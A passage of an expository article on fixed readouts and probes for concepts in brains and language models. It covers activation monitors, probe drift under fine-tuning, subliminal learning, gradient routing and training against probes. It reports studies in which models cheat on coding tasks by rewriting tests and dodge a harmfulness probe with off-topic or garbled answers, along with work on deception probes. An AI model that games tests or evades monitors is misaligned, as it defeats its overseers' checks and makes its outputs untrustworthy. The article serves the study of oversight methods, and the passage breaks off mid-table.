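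- The genome can't point directly at most of the concepts and mental events that interest us.

Turner thought the genome can't specify where most concepts are in the brain. It might be able to if concepts formed in the same relative places in everyone, because a circuit could then find the concept of a person at a certain distance from the early visual areas. Turner replied that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. The circuit would therefore miss the concept in their brains, and they would lose whatever concern for others it normally produced. Blind people do care about others, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care.

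Turner allowed for exceptions but thought them unlikely. He first put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at about 4 percent, raised it to 8 percent after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3 percent.

### Replies to Turner

One commenter suggested that the genome could identify a concept by example. It might encode about ten pictures of trees in compressed form, and once the brain had developed, a circuit could search for the neuron that responded most strongly to those pictures. The circuit wouldn't need the neuron's location in advance or an exact definition of a tree. To find the concept of death, it might search for something that follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act.

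Turner agreed that this was possible in theory but doubted that such complicated schemes would work in practice. He also thought that concepts like unconsciousness were themselves inaccessible to the genome. Another participant pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad, which would be odd if an inborn circuit attached fear to the concept as soon as it formed. People might also fear death simply because it would end everything else they value. These are good objections to death as an example, but they don't show that pointing by example fails in general.

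Animals had circuits for seeking food and avoiding danger long before they had a cortex. In another reply, a commenter argued that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily signals these circuits produce, so its concepts are connected to the circuits from the start. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that the genome can reach abstract concepts this way. The example shows that a learned concept can trigger an old response, but not how the two became connected.

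Someone else proposed what amounts to an alignment map. If the distances between concepts are similar in everyone, and the genome fixes where simple sensations register, the locations of those sensations might determine where everything else lies. Turner thought the case of blind people ruled this out too. Results from hyperalignment are another reason to doubt it. Rotations fitted on a few categories of still pictures didn't work for a film, and simple sensations may constrain the positions of abstract concepts just as poorly.

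### Learned predictors with hardwired teachers

Byrnes agrees with Turner that the genome can't wire a connection to a particular learned concept. In Byrnes's theory, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, and the steering subsystem has its own, simpler sensory processing. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can build that circuit without using the visual cortex.

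Byrnes proposes that innate reactions are connected to learned concepts by predictors that learn during life. Each predictor receives a broad set of input signals, produces an output, and gets a teaching signal that shows what the output should have been. Suppose a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and is hit in the face half a second later. The hit supplies the teaching signal. The predictor strengthens its connections to whichever inputs tend to be active just before a hit, and the golfer starts to flinch at the shout. Those inputs can include learned concepts, such as the knowledge that one is playing golf. The genome has to specify only the teaching signal and where the output goes.

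Byrnes sketches how this could explain imprinting in geese. Between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude inborn visual detector responds to anything that looks like a mother, and its response trains a predictor to recognize whatever the gosling is seeing. The predictor then stops learning, and its output goes to a fixed place where inborn circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes offers this as an example of the kind of algorithm to look for, not as an established account.

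Turner objected to an earlier use of imprinting in the discussion because imprinting depends on things an animal can sense directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can reach abstract concepts. That limits what imprinting can prove, but a predictor with a simple teaching signal could still learn to use abstract inputs, as in the golf example. Such learning can also go wrong, as when goslings raised without their mother imprint on boots or boxes because the inborn detector responds to them too.

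Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialized cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. In both accounts, the genome supplies a way of teaching the brain, and experience determines the connections.

### Addresses and examples in a network

A fixed readout looks for a feature along a preset direction in the network's activations. If training places the honesty direction at random in a layer with 4,096 units, the cosine between the two directions is typically only about 1/64 in magnitude, as in the earlier example.

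Suppose honest and dishonest statements are four standard deviations apart along the honesty direction, and activations vary equally in every direction. A readout along that direction would score a random honest statement above a random dishonest one 99.8 percent of the time. A fixed readout with a cosine of 1/64 to the honesty direction would do so only about 52 percent of the time, because the statements are a sixteenth of a standard deviation apart along it. With a cosine of −1/64, the rate would be about 48 percent.

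A probe points by example instead. The simplest way to fit one is to subtract the average activation vector of the negative examples from that of the positive examples:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

The threshold can be the score halfway between the two averages. In the two-unit example from the first section, network B is network A rotated by 90 degrees. In A, the honest statements average (1, 0) and the dishonest ones (−1, 0), so w = (2, 0). In B, the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so w = (0, 2). The same four labeled statements produce the right weights for each network, although the weights differ.

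A developer can therefore write the labeled examples and the fitting procedure before training, even though nobody can write the weights then. The commenter's tree pictures work the same way. However, the developer can run the procedure only after the network has learned the concept.

### How much data a probe needs

With few examples, chance differences between the two averages can swamp the feature. If activations vary equally in all d directions, the classes are D standard deviations apart, and there are n examples of each class, the cosine between the fitted weights and the true direction is roughly

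D / √(D² + 2d/n).

For d = 4,096 and D = 4, four examples per class give a cosine of about 0.09 and an AUROC of about 0.60. With 512 per class, the cosine is about 0.71 and the AUROC about 0.98. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are units, so small sets of examples can work much better than this. Alpman and Altun needed only a few dozen labeled examples to match several of their transferred probes.

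Logistic regression is another common way to fit a probe. It converts the weighted sum into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the activation vector and b is a constant. Training then adjusts w and b to minimize

−Σ [ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)],

where ℓ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Confident mistakes cost the most, so they change the weights the most.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different answers when the examples are unbalanced. Suppose in network A, three of every four honest examples are formal, and three of every four dishonest examples are informal. The difference of means is then (2, 1), which partly measures formality. Logistic regression moves closer to (1, 0) as training continues, because formality mispredicts the label in a quarter of the examples. But if every honest example is formal and every dishonest one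 is informal, both methods give the two units equal weight, and the resulting probe gives the same score to an honest informal statement and a dishonest formal one.

### Testing a probe on new situations

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would usually contain the same accidental patterns, so it wouldn't expose such a mistake. Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their cyberattack probes on prompts that differed from the training prompts. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed within up to about a million tokens of code.

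| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Average with learned weights, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
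| Highest score for each of 20 learned directions, added together | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt failed on long prompts because it dilutes the evidence. A 100-token attack makes up only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the highest scores avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt offers many chances for a high score. The windowed average was a workable compromise. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

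Some of these probes also start from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on a separate set of prompts. In their tests, the choice of design mattered much more than the probe's seed. Selecting the best seed lowered the weighted error rate by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while the gap between the best design and the simple average was 3.9 points.

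### Probes as monitors

Probes can also generalize well from artificial examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes on synthetic conversations to recognize situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data, performing about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that combining a probe with a task-specific prompt required less data but more computation. When computation was limited, probes on dictionary features did better than probes on raw activations.

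Developers often use a monitor that needs little compute to decide which conversations to inspect more closely. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The paper also reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved detection. At Google, Kramár and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cases where their probe was uncertain, about 8 percent of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates was large.

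A probe for a difficult concept can require a lot of training data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger probe that researchers at Reflection AI built for the company's language model Beam. It has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Its accuracy was still improving after training on more than a million labeled passages. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model that read the text.

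At a stricter threshold, the probe detected 92.1 percent of harmful synthetic conversations but only 72.7 percent of harmful real ones. The probe was trained on long conversations, and language models did better than it on isolated requests when few false alarms were acceptable.

The labels also determined what the probe could find. Alfano and colleagues trained probes on the same conversations, using either a label for each passage or one label per conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the passage-trained probes scored 0.89 to 0.90 at locating harmful requests, and the conversation-trained ones scored 0.60 to 0.65. But the conversation-trained probes were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. The two sets of probes had learned related but different concepts.

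### Refitting after the model changes

A monitor for one model won't generally work on another trained from a new seed, but engineers can keep the labeled conversations. To obtain activations, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on recorded conversations, including some that other models had produced. An engineer could run the same conversations through Beam's successor and fit new weights without labeling the text again. This works when the label depends only on the text, as with a harmful request, but not when it depends on the model, as with sycophancy.

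The best layer and the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms may also change, so they need rechecking along with the weights. In *Undercurrent*, engineers use a configuration file to specify which layers and token positions to record and what should happen if a probe doesn't respond in time. These locations are useful because the engineer has already fitted the probe to the finished model.

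Brains may face a similar problem if their concepts change with experience. A commenter on Byrnes's imprinting sketch pointed out that a predictor that stops learning could gradually stop recognizing the mother. Byrnes considered letting the predictor train on its own confident judgments, but worried that it might drift toward meaningless patterns. An engineer who relabels data with an old monitor's outputs takes the same risk, so new labels from an independent source are safer.

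### Where the examples run out

When a probe fails to distinguish honesty from formality, a developer can add honest informal statements to the training data. This remedy fails if nobody can label the missing cases. Suppose one direction in a network represents whether a claim is true, and another represents whether a human expert would believe it. The two directions match on every claim that experts judge correctly. A probe fitted on those claims could track either direction or a mixture of them, and only claims that experts misjudge would show which it tracks.

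Researchers study this problem as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. The commenter who proposed the tree pictures noted this connection. He thought pointing by example probably works for people and many current networks, but that the genome's solution might not scale to systems much more capable than people, because such systems could use unfamiliar concepts.

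Good performance on labeled cases also doesn't show that a monitor detects the internal state its name suggests. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to tell whether a hint or an inserted instruction had changed a model's answer. The monitors were small sets of added weights that could process the whole conversation, so they were more flexible than linear probes. Some received the activations from the run that produced the answer. Others received activations from the same model processing the text after the researchers had paraphrased it, reformatted it or added a system prompt.

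Monitors with the original activations always did best on average, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best alternative. For one model with 14 billion weights, the original activations gave 0.96 and the reformatted text 0.95. Much of the monitors' success therefore came from information that another reading of the conversation could supply. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior. Cases like these, where the text alone is a poor guide to what the model is doing, would be the most informative tests of an honesty monitor, provided someone can still establish the right label independently.

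## Fixing in advance where a feature will form

A fixed readout fails across seeds because training leaves a feature's location to chance. Developers can remove some of that chance by starting from a trained network in which the feature already has a location, or by changing the training so that the feature forms in a chosen place.

### Probes on fine-tuned models

For a new use, companies usually fine-tune a language model they already have instead of training one from random weights. The fine-tuned version keeps much of the original's coordinate system, so a probe fitted on the original can be used on every later version without refitting.

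In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on two chat models, froze the probes and retested them after twelve kinds of update to the models. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, only 1.9 percent of tests showed a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC. The figure was 43 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 54 percent when LoRA was applied to a quantized model.

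The results also depended on what the probe detected. The table combines all the updates.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before the update | Tests with a loss of at least 0.05 (%) | Tests ending below 0.70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9 | 4.3 |
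| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1 | 28.4 |

The weakest probes lost the most, partly because of how the geometry works. If fine-tuning turns a feature's direction by an angle θ, the separation between the two classes along the old direction shrinks by a factor of cos θ. If activations vary equally in all directions, a probe that starts at 0.848 loses about 0.05 after a turn of 36 degrees, while a probe that starts at 0.993 loses that much only after a turn of about 50 degrees. The choice of fine-tuning data also mattered, since training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to the probe for personal information.

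Newly fitted probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired every probe that needed it by realigning the activations, without new labels.

### Features that appear only in later training

A probe fitted on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, can't find a feature that develops during later training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in both, and the base model's direction could be used to change how the trained version judged statements. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two. The trained version's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had limited effect in the trained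 version.

This seems to conflict with the stability of Duan's first probe, which involves a similar distinction, but Duan's models had already learned to refuse before the probes were fitted. Du and colleagues compared models from before and after refusal training. A developer who wants to use a fixed readout for honesty during fine-tuning therefore needs to know whether the base model already represents honesty.

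Steering vectors transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning, then moved them between models in the same family. Vectors from instruction-tuned or math-tuned relatives gave base models 28 to 74 percent of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave.

A dictionary trained on a base model often works almost as well on a fine-tuned version. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced activations in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with reconstructions from a base-model dictionary. This raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the dictionary performed almost equally in both. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to study later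 versions of that model.

*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that transfer worked well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B. Even where transfer worked, the dictionaries couldn't reconstruct a few unusually large activations, such as those at the start of a text. A dictionary that does well overall can also miss part of a particular feature. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a base-model dictionary reconstructed a Gemma chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data.

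The copies have to start from the same trained network, because Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances make copies diverge much more easily early in training.

### Subliminal learning

Experiments on subliminal learning provide less direct evidence about shared starting points. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes starts to prefer cats too. Cloud, Le and colleagues found this with several GPT models and a Qwen model when teacher and student began as the same model, but not when the two were initialized independently.

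They explained the effect with an argument about gradients. Let θ₀ be the common starting weights and L a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes a small step of size ε down the gradient of L, in the direction Δ = −∇L(θ₀). On some unrelated input, its outputs change by about εJΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. The student now takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

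ηε JᵀJΔ,

and this changes L by about

−ηε ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student's step either lowers L or leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student has different starting weights, it has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for other reasons, so the product can have either sign.

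The argument covers one small step, and later experiments show that the effect also occurs between models that are not identical. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested small Pythia models trained on the same text. The researchers measured how much each student's probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal exceeded that of a matched control, and counted the students that scored higher than every control.

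| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control (%) | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19 | 0.8 |

All four effects were statistically significant, which contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared starting weights are required because only very similar networks connect a bias to the same shifts in output. But the effect was far stronger when the student began as the same trained model. Sharing only the random starting weights helped less, and in a second model family, OLMo, it helped no more than sharing only the training text.

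The researchers also found that the PolyPythia models released as having different weight seeds did not have them, so they trained two new models. Results that rely on those released models to isolate the effect of starting weights may need rechecking.

Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from the numbers it generated. These probabilities cover animal names too, so the signal is more related to the trait than it seems. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost none of the trait passed from a 160-million-weight Pythia model to a larger one when the researchers left out animal names.

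*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the LoRA method, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also found it after training all of the student's weights. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's own attempts, and the trait still passed to the student through the scores. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the scoring model on a different network.

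Subliminal learning experiments show that a common origin makes two networks respond alike to training, but they don't test whether the networks share coordinates. If someone reordered the student's units before training, the student would pick up the trait just as easily, even though a readout fixed to one unit would fail. The evidence that the networks keep the same coordinates comes from the frozen probes.

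### Routing gradients to a chosen place

A developer who starts from random weights can instead control which weights learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with masks. If a is a unit's activation and m is its mask for a given example, the software replaces a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The unit's output is unchanged for any m. If m is 0, though, the example can't change the weights that produce that output.

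In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 303 million weights and chose the first coordinate of the residual stream to represent California. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradient to every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with the chosen coordinate were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California.

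The researchers chose the coordinate before training, which is close to what a fixed readout needs. They used it to steer the model but didn't test how accurately its value detects California in a text. Other directions may also represent the concept.

The related states appeared there even though the researchers had not routed them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it for related examples, which reduces the pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere.

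Most later work assigns a concept to a block of units and tests the assignment by deleting the block. If the related ability disappears and is slow to return with retraining, it probably didn't form elsewhere in the network. In an early test with virology, deletion also badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text, and the model needed brief further training to recover.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage. They trained a model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block for biology. Articles labeled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved units off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights.

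The method carried a penalty equivalent to 5 to 6 percent of the training compute. After deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained without biology or related fields. In a smaller experiment that reserved units for Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. From this text, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as it would from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, about 0.7 percent as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

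*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights, adding a separate module for each of several subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. When half the labels were missing, deleting a module removed more of the model's knowledge of its subject than filtering the labeled texts out of the training data did.

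Routing can also separate kinds of behavior. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model programming puzzles that it could cheat on by rewriting the test. A monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating, and when it flagged an attempt, only a removable set of added units learned from it. The model came to cheat this way on up to 38 percent of attempts, but almost never cheated once the researchers removed those units. These results are averages over eight seeds, so they don't depend on a single run.

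In all these cases the developer knows which block to read, but not what each unit in it does. The units within a block are still interchangeable, so their roles can differ between seeds. A fixed readout could measure the block's total activity, and Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in a module as a sign that the model is using the corresponding ability. That would show that the model is using its knowledge of virology, for example, but not what conclusion that knowledge leads to.

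### Assigning a direction or a unit

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, fix the direction itself. They scale each activation vector z to length 1 and add a penalty to the loss for labeled examples of the concept:

1 − z·v,

where v is the direction they have chosen. The penalty is 0 when the example lies exactly along v.

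The experiment used small networks that compress and reconstruct colors, and assigned red to the first of four coordinates. About 83 labeled examples out of 96,064 were enough. All 60 networks, trained from different seeds, arranged their colors as intended, and the one chosen for closer study still reconstructed them almost perfectly. Researchers could therefore have written a readout for red, with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), before training.

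Other concepts can still use the assigned coordinate. When the researchers deleted it, the network lost cyan as well as red. They solved this by adding a penalty that pushed all examples away from the coordinate, while the labels pulled red toward it. The networks had only four or five coordinates at that layer, so it is unclear how well the method would work for an abstract concept in a language model.

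A concept bottleneck gives each concept on a list its own unit and makes the network's answer depend only on those units. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether a bird has a red beak and webbed feet, then name the species from these estimates. Designers choose which unit represents which concept before training. Earlier layers must also represent the concept in some form to compute the estimate, but later layers can use it only through its unit. The unit's exact value might still carry information beyond the concept it is labeled with.

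The main drawback is that the answer can't use any concept missing from the list. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) note in *Language in a Bottle* that such models often did worse than ordinary ones and needed people to specify the concepts. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 write candidate concepts instead, and their models were about as accurate as ordinary image classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the design to language models. A complete list of concepts is much harder to write for open-ended text than for a fixed set of image categories.

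### Topographic networks

Topographic networks constrain only how units are arranged relative to one another. The designer gives each unit a position on a grid and penalizes the network when nearby units respond differently or distant ones respond alike. *Beyond topography* (2025) uses the loss

average over pairs i, j of (Sᵢⱼ − 1/(dᵢⱼ + 1))²,

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the two units' activations and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the grid. Neighbors one step apart should have a similarity of 0.5, and units nine steps apart a similarity of 0.1. This discourages the network from building copies of a feature in distant places.

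The loss doesn't determine where on the grid a feature forms. A square grid can be rotated or reflected in eight ways without changing any distances, so a cluster of units for faces could form in any of the four corners with the same loss. The random starting weights can determine which corner it is. In the brain, inherited connections from the senses help determine the coarse layout.

The drop in performance varies. The language model in *TopoLM* (2024) had a loss of 3.075 on new text, compared with 2.966 without the spatial penalty, so it gave each correct token about 10 percent less probability on average. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) reports brain-like maps in several vision and language models without a significant loss of performance. In *Beyond topography*, a stronger penalty made the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which could leave less room for minor features.

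### Concepts nobody foresaw

Topographic training needs no labels, but it doesn't control where a particular concept will form. Every method that does control this requires the designer to name the concept and supply labels or data for it before training. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) warns that if the list of concepts omits important ones, explanations based on it may be incomplete or skewed.

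Absorption relaxes this requirement a little. In one of Ward and colleagues' small test environments, a model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed", and the monitor never flagged "indeed". Routing only the flagged cases suppressed the unflagged ones too. But the unflagged cases were close variants of a behavior the designers already knew about. Ordinary training would still determine where a concept unlike any of the labeled ones forms.

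Honesty is difficult for a different reason. As with sycophancy, the right label depends on the model itself, so a developer can't label examples until there is a model to question.

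## Rewarding or penalising internal features during training

A developer can wait until a model has learned to represent honesty, then fit a readout to that representation and use the readout in further training, without having to predict where the feature will form. But further training can move the feature, so a readout that measures honesty at first may gradually come to measure something else.

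### Adding a readout to the objective

The basic objective is

L = L_task + λ·r(h),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, h is the activation vector at one layer, r is the readout and λ sets how much the reading counts. If r measures dishonesty, a positive λ penalizes it. If r measures honesty, a negative λ rewards it.

A linear readout of a layer's activations h has the form r(h) = w·h + b, so its gradient with respect to h is w. If the gradient of a penalty on r passes through the activations, training changes the weights before that layer to push h along −w, which is the same direction for every input. The penalty does not directly change the later layers, which turn h into an answer.

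The reading can instead serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The software samples several answers, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose four answers to a question have honesty readings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A simple version of the method raises the probability of the first two answers, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, and lowers the probability of the other two, with strengths of 0.2 and 0.4. This can change any weight in the network, but no gradient passes through the readout, so the weights change only to make some answers more or less likely.

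The developer also has to choose which network's features to measure. Prasad and colleagues computed their reward by running text from the model in training through a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy always produces the same reading for the same text, so the model in training can increase its reward only by writing something different. Its own features can change without affecting the measurement.

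A developer who uses a readout during training can freeze its weights or refit them as training continues. A frozen readout keeps pushing the model's activations along the original direction even after the feature has moved, while a refitted one pushes them along whichever direction currently separates the labelled examples.

### How far features move

In the earlier two-unit layer, the first unit tracks honesty and the second tracks formality, so a frozen readout for honesty has the weights (1, 0). Suppose training turns both features by about 37 degrees. Honesty now lies along (0.8, 0.6) and formality along (−0.6, 0.8), and the readout returns

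0.8 × honesty − 0.6 × formality,

where each feature is 1 or −1. The cosine between the readout and the honesty direction is 0.8, so the reading keeps 80 percent of the honesty signal. But it has also picked up formality. Making a dishonest statement honest raises the score by 1.6, and making a formal statement informal raises it by 1.2. If the cosine falls to 0.6, informality earns more than honesty.

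Ordinary fine-tuning can change a feature's direction. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked the direction for refusing harmful requests through three rounds of fine-tuning. The final direction had a cosine of 0.737 with the original in a Mistral model and 0.891 in a Llama model. When the researchers mixed stored examples back into the training, a method called replay, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 0.72 to 0.99 even though the cosine was still only 0.718. Another replay method, DER, kept the cosine at 0.976 or above in both models, so the choice of training method can greatly reduce the drift.

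A feature that moves during training may also become harder to read. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports on a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its coding. The score of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change was rotation and how much was lost information.

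### Refitting schedules and held-out probes

The most thorough test of refitting probes during training is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). For the simplest probe, the researchers ran 5,000 fitting steps at the start and another 2,000 after every update to the model. They used the same 1,500 labeled answers each time but recomputed the activations. Over 50 updates, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each update worked about as well as adjusting the old one.

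Refitting makes a change in the score harder to interpret, because both the probe and the activations may have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted truth probes on a model's conversations with an ally and tested them on conversations with a rival, whom the model might deceive. Under one version of the instructions, a frozen probe and a refitted one both scored 1.000 on the ally conversations, but on the rival conversations the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. If a model says only true things in the examples, a probe that tracks what the model says can fit them as well as one that tracks the truth. The labeled examples for refitting therefore need to include lies.

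Freezing isn't always better. In another of the paper's tests, frozen directions scored 0.282 on a new task, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

Researchers can also set some probes aside before training and fit new ones afterward, as Wehner and Fritz (2025) did in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. If the training probe gets worse while the others stay accurate, the feature has probably moved relative to that probe. If new probes also get worse, the information has become weaker or less accessible to a linear readout. Neither check replaces a test of behavior, because training on a readout can change where a network holds information without changing what it does.

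### Training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tried two ways of using a toxicity probe on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. First, they trained the model on toxic online comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, with a weight of 1. The gradient passed through the activations.

In the other experiment, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer the least toxic answer over the most toxic. The probe only labeled the answers, so no gradient passed through it. For comparison, they also used labels from a separate classifier that used only the text.

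| Training | Toxic responses (%) | AUROC of new probes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–23 | – |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, probe penalty | 35 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15 | 0.992 |

The penalty had little effect, since the drop from 38 to 35 percent is only three responses across 100 test prompts. DPO worked better, and probe labels were nearly as useful as labels from the text classifier.

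More surprisingly, the last column shows that new probes did worst after the training that used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that using probe scores to choose the preferred answers encourages the model to keep the features that separate those answers. They ran each experiment with only one seed and describe the results as noisy, so this explanation needs further testing.

### Training against harmfulness and dishonesty

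*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* passed the gradient through the activations but used larger models. Its loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's reading and positive values indicate harmfulness or dishonesty. The pressure stops once z reaches −1, which leaves the model free to arrange everything else. A second term in the objective kept its responses to ordinary instructions close to the original model's.

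In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers used a Llama model whose refusals they had removed and a Mistral model without built-in moderation. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the score for harmful answers stayed above 0.40. Continuously updating the probes substantially reduced harmful answers and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

Some of the improvement took forms a developer wouldn't want. At most 1 percent of the selected models' responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other responses were garbled, especially Mistral's. The probe could penalize harmfulness, but it didn't specify what a good answer was.

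The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers fitted probes on examples in which a model had been told to lie or be honest, so no outsider had to guess its intentions. They trained Qwen3-14B against these probes and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a group of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. Its answers stayed coherent, and it challenged false premises more often.

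These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best version of each model using the same 100 MASK prompts. The ranking of the three methods is also uncertain with so few prompts. But the rise from 0.47 is large, and it is more relevant to an honesty reward than the toxicity results are.

New linear probes still worked after training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on instructed lies, compared with 0.99 for the original model. On MASK, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to between 0.69 and 0.72. A monitor that is excellent at detecting instructed lies could therefore still be mediocre at detecting lies told under pressure.

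### Features as rewards

Only part of the 58 percent reduction in hallucinations that Prasad and colleagues reported came from changing the model's ordinary writing. The reduction has three components:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer false claims in the trained model's ordinary writing | 10 |
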